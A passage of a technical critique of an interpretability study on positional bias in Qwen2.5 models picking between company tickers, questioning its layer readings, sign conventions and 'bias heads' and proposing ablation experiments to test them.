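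They also write that the larger model spreads the bias more widely. It has more heads on the list, but they are a smaller share of its total (13 of 1,920, compared with 5 of 336 in the smaller model).

### Problems with the layer readings

The first analysis isn't direct logit attribution in the usual sense, because it measures the accumulated residual stream rather than each component's output. Most of its measurements also come from token positions that affect the answer only through later attention. The band of layers therefore shows where a difference between the tickers becomes visible, but not which components produced it.

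The formula also omits the final normalisation, and the residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it. If it became four times as long between layer 10 and layer 40 without changing direction, the reading would quadruple, although a normalised logit lens would give the same value at both layers. A cut at the 90th percentile of all readings would then select late layers even if nothing relevant had happened there. This may explain some of the concentration in later layers.

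Leaving out the division doesn't affect the ranking analysis, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The normalisation's learned gains could change the order, but TransformerLens, the software library the study used, merges them into the unembedding by default.

The finding about token positions follows partly from the causal mask and the prompt's layout. The strongest readings were in the second half of the prompt, where the options are. Because of the causal mask, the residual stream can't contain a comparison between two companies until both names have appeared. The system message comes first and is about as long as the question, so the second half of the prompt is probably little more than the question itself.

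Dimino and colleagues contradict themselves about template 2. In the methods, they say it gives the criterion first and the companies afterwards. In the results, they twice say it puts the companies first, and they use this to explain why it shows a bias in early layers. Either they swapped the labels during the analysis or they misdescribed the template in the text. Until we know which, the early signal can't be assigned to either sentence pattern, and their explanation for it has no support.

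The ranking analysis has a similar problem with its signs. The study sorts logits in descending order, so the ticker with the higher logit has the lower rank. It then subtracts the second ticker's rank from the first's, so a negative result means the first ticker is ahead. The study defines its "win rate" as how often the result is negative, but interprets it as how often the second ticker is ahead.

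They conclude from the win rates that the 1.5B model favours the first slot while the 7B and 14B models slightly favour the second. For the 7B model, this contradicts their own behavioural table, in which the first slot gains between 23 and 83 points on all ten criteria. Correcting the definition would imply that the 7B model favours the first slot, but also that the 1.5B model favours the second, even though the 1.5B model's behaviour shows a stronger primacy bias than the 7B model's.

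At the final token position, the reading after the last layer is the model's output, so its direction must match the model's behaviour on the same prompts. The behavioural table for the 7B model covers only template 1 and the Default style, so the model could behave very differently on the other prompts, but an error in the analysis seems more likely.

Risk also stands out in the ranking analysis for its pronounced spikes, especially in the smaller models. Yet it has the smallest behavioural shift of all ten criteria in the 1.5B model and the second smallest in the 7B model, so the spikes aren't closely related to how much the order affects the choice.

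### Where the heads come from

The listed heads come from the ablation analysis, so the study is not evidence that direct logit attribution can find shared causes of positional bias, even though its results are easiest to summarise that way.

In the 14B model, the two analyses point to different layers. Of the 13 heads, one is in layer 25, one in layer 29 and four in layer 30, all below the band that starts at layer 32. None is above layer 36, although the band continues to the end of the network. Both analyses could still be right, because a head in layer 30 can change what later layers write, and *Opening LLM Judges* reported a similar gap between attribution and knockout. But Dimino and colleagues describe the heads as lying within the band, and a researcher who searched only there would have missed the six below it.

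The result for head 0.7 in the 7B model is especially doubtful because the head is in the first layer. Setting its output to zero disturbs the input to every later layer, so the resulting change in the logit difference may reflect general damage to the model.

The overlaps between templates are more encouraging. The study found overlaps of about 40% or more in all three models, while two random tenths of the heads would be expected to overlap by 10%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the right baseline is uncertain because the study doesn't give the length of its lists. A tenth of the heads in the 1.5B model is 34, and two lists of 34 can't overlap by exactly 39.5%, whether that figure is the share of common members or the Jaccard index, so the lists must have had some other length.

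The baseline also depends on how the heads are spread over the layers. In each model, the universal heads, excluding head 0.7, span exactly a quarter of the layers. If each complete list contained a tenth of all heads, all within that quarter, two unrelated lists would share 40% of their members, close to the overlap reported in the study. The complete lists are much longer and probably more spread out, so a baseline from layer-matched random lists should be between 10% and 40%.

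If we again leave out head 0.7, the remaining 22 heads all lie between 52% and 82% of the way through their networks, and the averages for the three models are 69%, 68% and 66%. Something that matters for these prompts therefore seems to happen at about the same relative depth in all three models. The study makes this match sound weaker than it is by contrasting the deep heads of the smaller models with those of the 14B model, which it places early in the second half of the network.

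### Bias heads or answer heads?

A cut at the 90th percentile always selects a tenth of the heads, even if the model has no bias. For Dividends, the 14B model had a shift of 0.0 and an r of 0.11, which was not statistically significant, but the cut would still have added nearly 200 heads to the comparison. It would have added as many for each of the five other criteria with a shift of 0.0. Their values of r were statistically significant and ranged from 0.17 for Innovation to 0.53 for Growth.

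The study identifies 13 bias heads in a model that shows almost no bias on most of the prompts. These heads might always push towards the first slot but be outweighed by a strong preference for one company, in which case the effect of position would be visible in the logits. Or they might help produce any answer to a question of this form, in which case they would recur across criteria and templates without having much to do with position.

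The second reading has some independent support. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that select an option in a multiple-choice question by its content. A head attends most to the tokens whose *key* vectors best match its *query* vector. For each head, they compared the query at the last token of the prompt with the key at the end of each option's line, using both vectors as they are before the model adds position information. They counted the option with the best match as the head's choice. In many models, the best heads chose the right answer more often than the model did.

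In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of these heads were in layers 16 to 22, the same range that the model's five universal bias heads span. Head 21.11, one of three that Tulchinskii and colleagues single out as reliable across datasets, is also on the list of bias heads.

A single shared head is weak evidence, because random lists of five and three heads from the 84 in layers 16 to 22 would have at least one head in common about 17% of the time. The shared layers are stronger evidence. Across model sizes, the bias heads are alike mainly in their depth, and this model also selects answers by content at that depth.

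When Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of all the selecting heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, the model's accuracy fell nearly to chance. Zeroing a selecting head changes the logit difference between two options, which is what the bias study measured. Averaging the signed scores over both orders of the options would remove such heads from the list, but Dimino and colleagues don't say whether they did this before applying the cut.

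This evidence does not rule out that head 21.11 contributes to positional bias. The selecting heads were sometimes biased towards particular options, in a pattern similar to the whole model's, so a head can select by content and still have a position part. The prompts also differed in format, with lettered options on separate lines in the multiple-choice questions and two tickers in a sentence in the financial ones.

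At 14B, the model favours the first slot on Risk in the Default style but the second slot on Growth in the Conservative style. If the same 13 heads drive the bias in both cases, the direction of their effect must depend on the prompt. The real cause would then be whatever sets that direction, which could be a set of earlier components that differs between the two prompts.

In a later study, *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked for a single MLP neuron that could control whether a model tends to recommend buying or selling stocks. In five models, the neurons they selected were in the middle-to-late layers. They note that this is qualitatively similar to the positional-bias results in Qwen2.5, but don't treat it as evidence of a shared mechanism. A tendency to buy and a tendency to pick the first-listed company are different biases, so finding both at a similar depth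 suggests that many kinds of decision form there.

### The missing intervention

Dimino and colleagues scored heads by deleting them one at a time. They didn't test whether the listed heads drive the bias by deleting them together and checking whether the first-slot shift gets smaller. The 1.5B model might therefore keep its shift of 62 to 83 points after losing all five of its bias heads. They also didn't compare the listed heads with random ones or hold back any criteria from the selection.

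Park and colleagues came closer to a test of this kind for the bias they studied. They split 427 stock tickers in half. They used one half to work out how much to add to a neuron's activation to reach a chosen balance between buying and selling, then tested whether the same amount gave the same balance on the other half. On a scale from −1 (always sell) to 1 (always buy), adjusting the best neuron in Qwen3-8B gave a root-mean-square error of only 0.038. They also ran seven standard benchmarks to check that the change didn't damage the model's other abilities.

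Even this doesn't show that the neuron causes the model's original bias. In Qwen3-8B, four of the five best candidates could each move the model all the way from always selling to always buying, so a neuron's ability to control the decision is weak evidence of where the bias came from. Evidence about the cause has to come from ablation.

### Runs that would settle the claim

The most useful check would be to split each head's scores into a position part and a content part, which would show whether head 21.11 pushes the model toward a slot or toward a particular company. This might not need any new runs, because the ablation covered ordered pairs, so every head should already have a score in each order.

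A real direct logit attribution would also take little compute, since each model would need only one run for each of its 6,120 Default-style prompts. It would show how many of the 23 listed heads write the bias directly to the output and how many act through later components.

A researcher would then need to remove the heads as a group. One way is to choose the heads using nine of the companies, replace their outputs with averages, and measure the position part on the 72 ordered pairs among the other nine. Random heads from the same layers would serve as a control. The 1.5B model is a good place to start because its bias is so large. If the content part shrinks as much as the position part, the heads are probably answer heads.

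At 14B, the most informative prompts are Risk in the Default style and Growth in the Conservative style. If the 13 heads cause the bias in both, removing them should bring both shifts closer to zero, from 28.1 and −48.8 respectively. If only one shift moves, the heads aren't universal even within this model.

To be "universal", the finding would also have to hold for prompts that allow more than a ticker as the answer. When Buchanan and Foster let models explain themselves before answering, the position part went from +0.30 to −1.14 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. The important heads may change as well. Alam scored the heads of Qwen2.5-7B for social bias when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.49. The reasoning-first scores are based on just nine usable answers, so this is only weak evidence.

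Testing more sizes would help too. The Qwen2.5 family also includes models with 0.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters. If the listed heads were at the same relative depth in all seven sizes, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation than it is with only three.

Outsiders could do most of this work, because the models are open and the prompts are simple. They would have to guess some of the companies, because the study doesn't list them all. In the conference version, Dimino and colleagues still only promise to release the code and data "on acceptance". They leave activation patching and other model families to future work.
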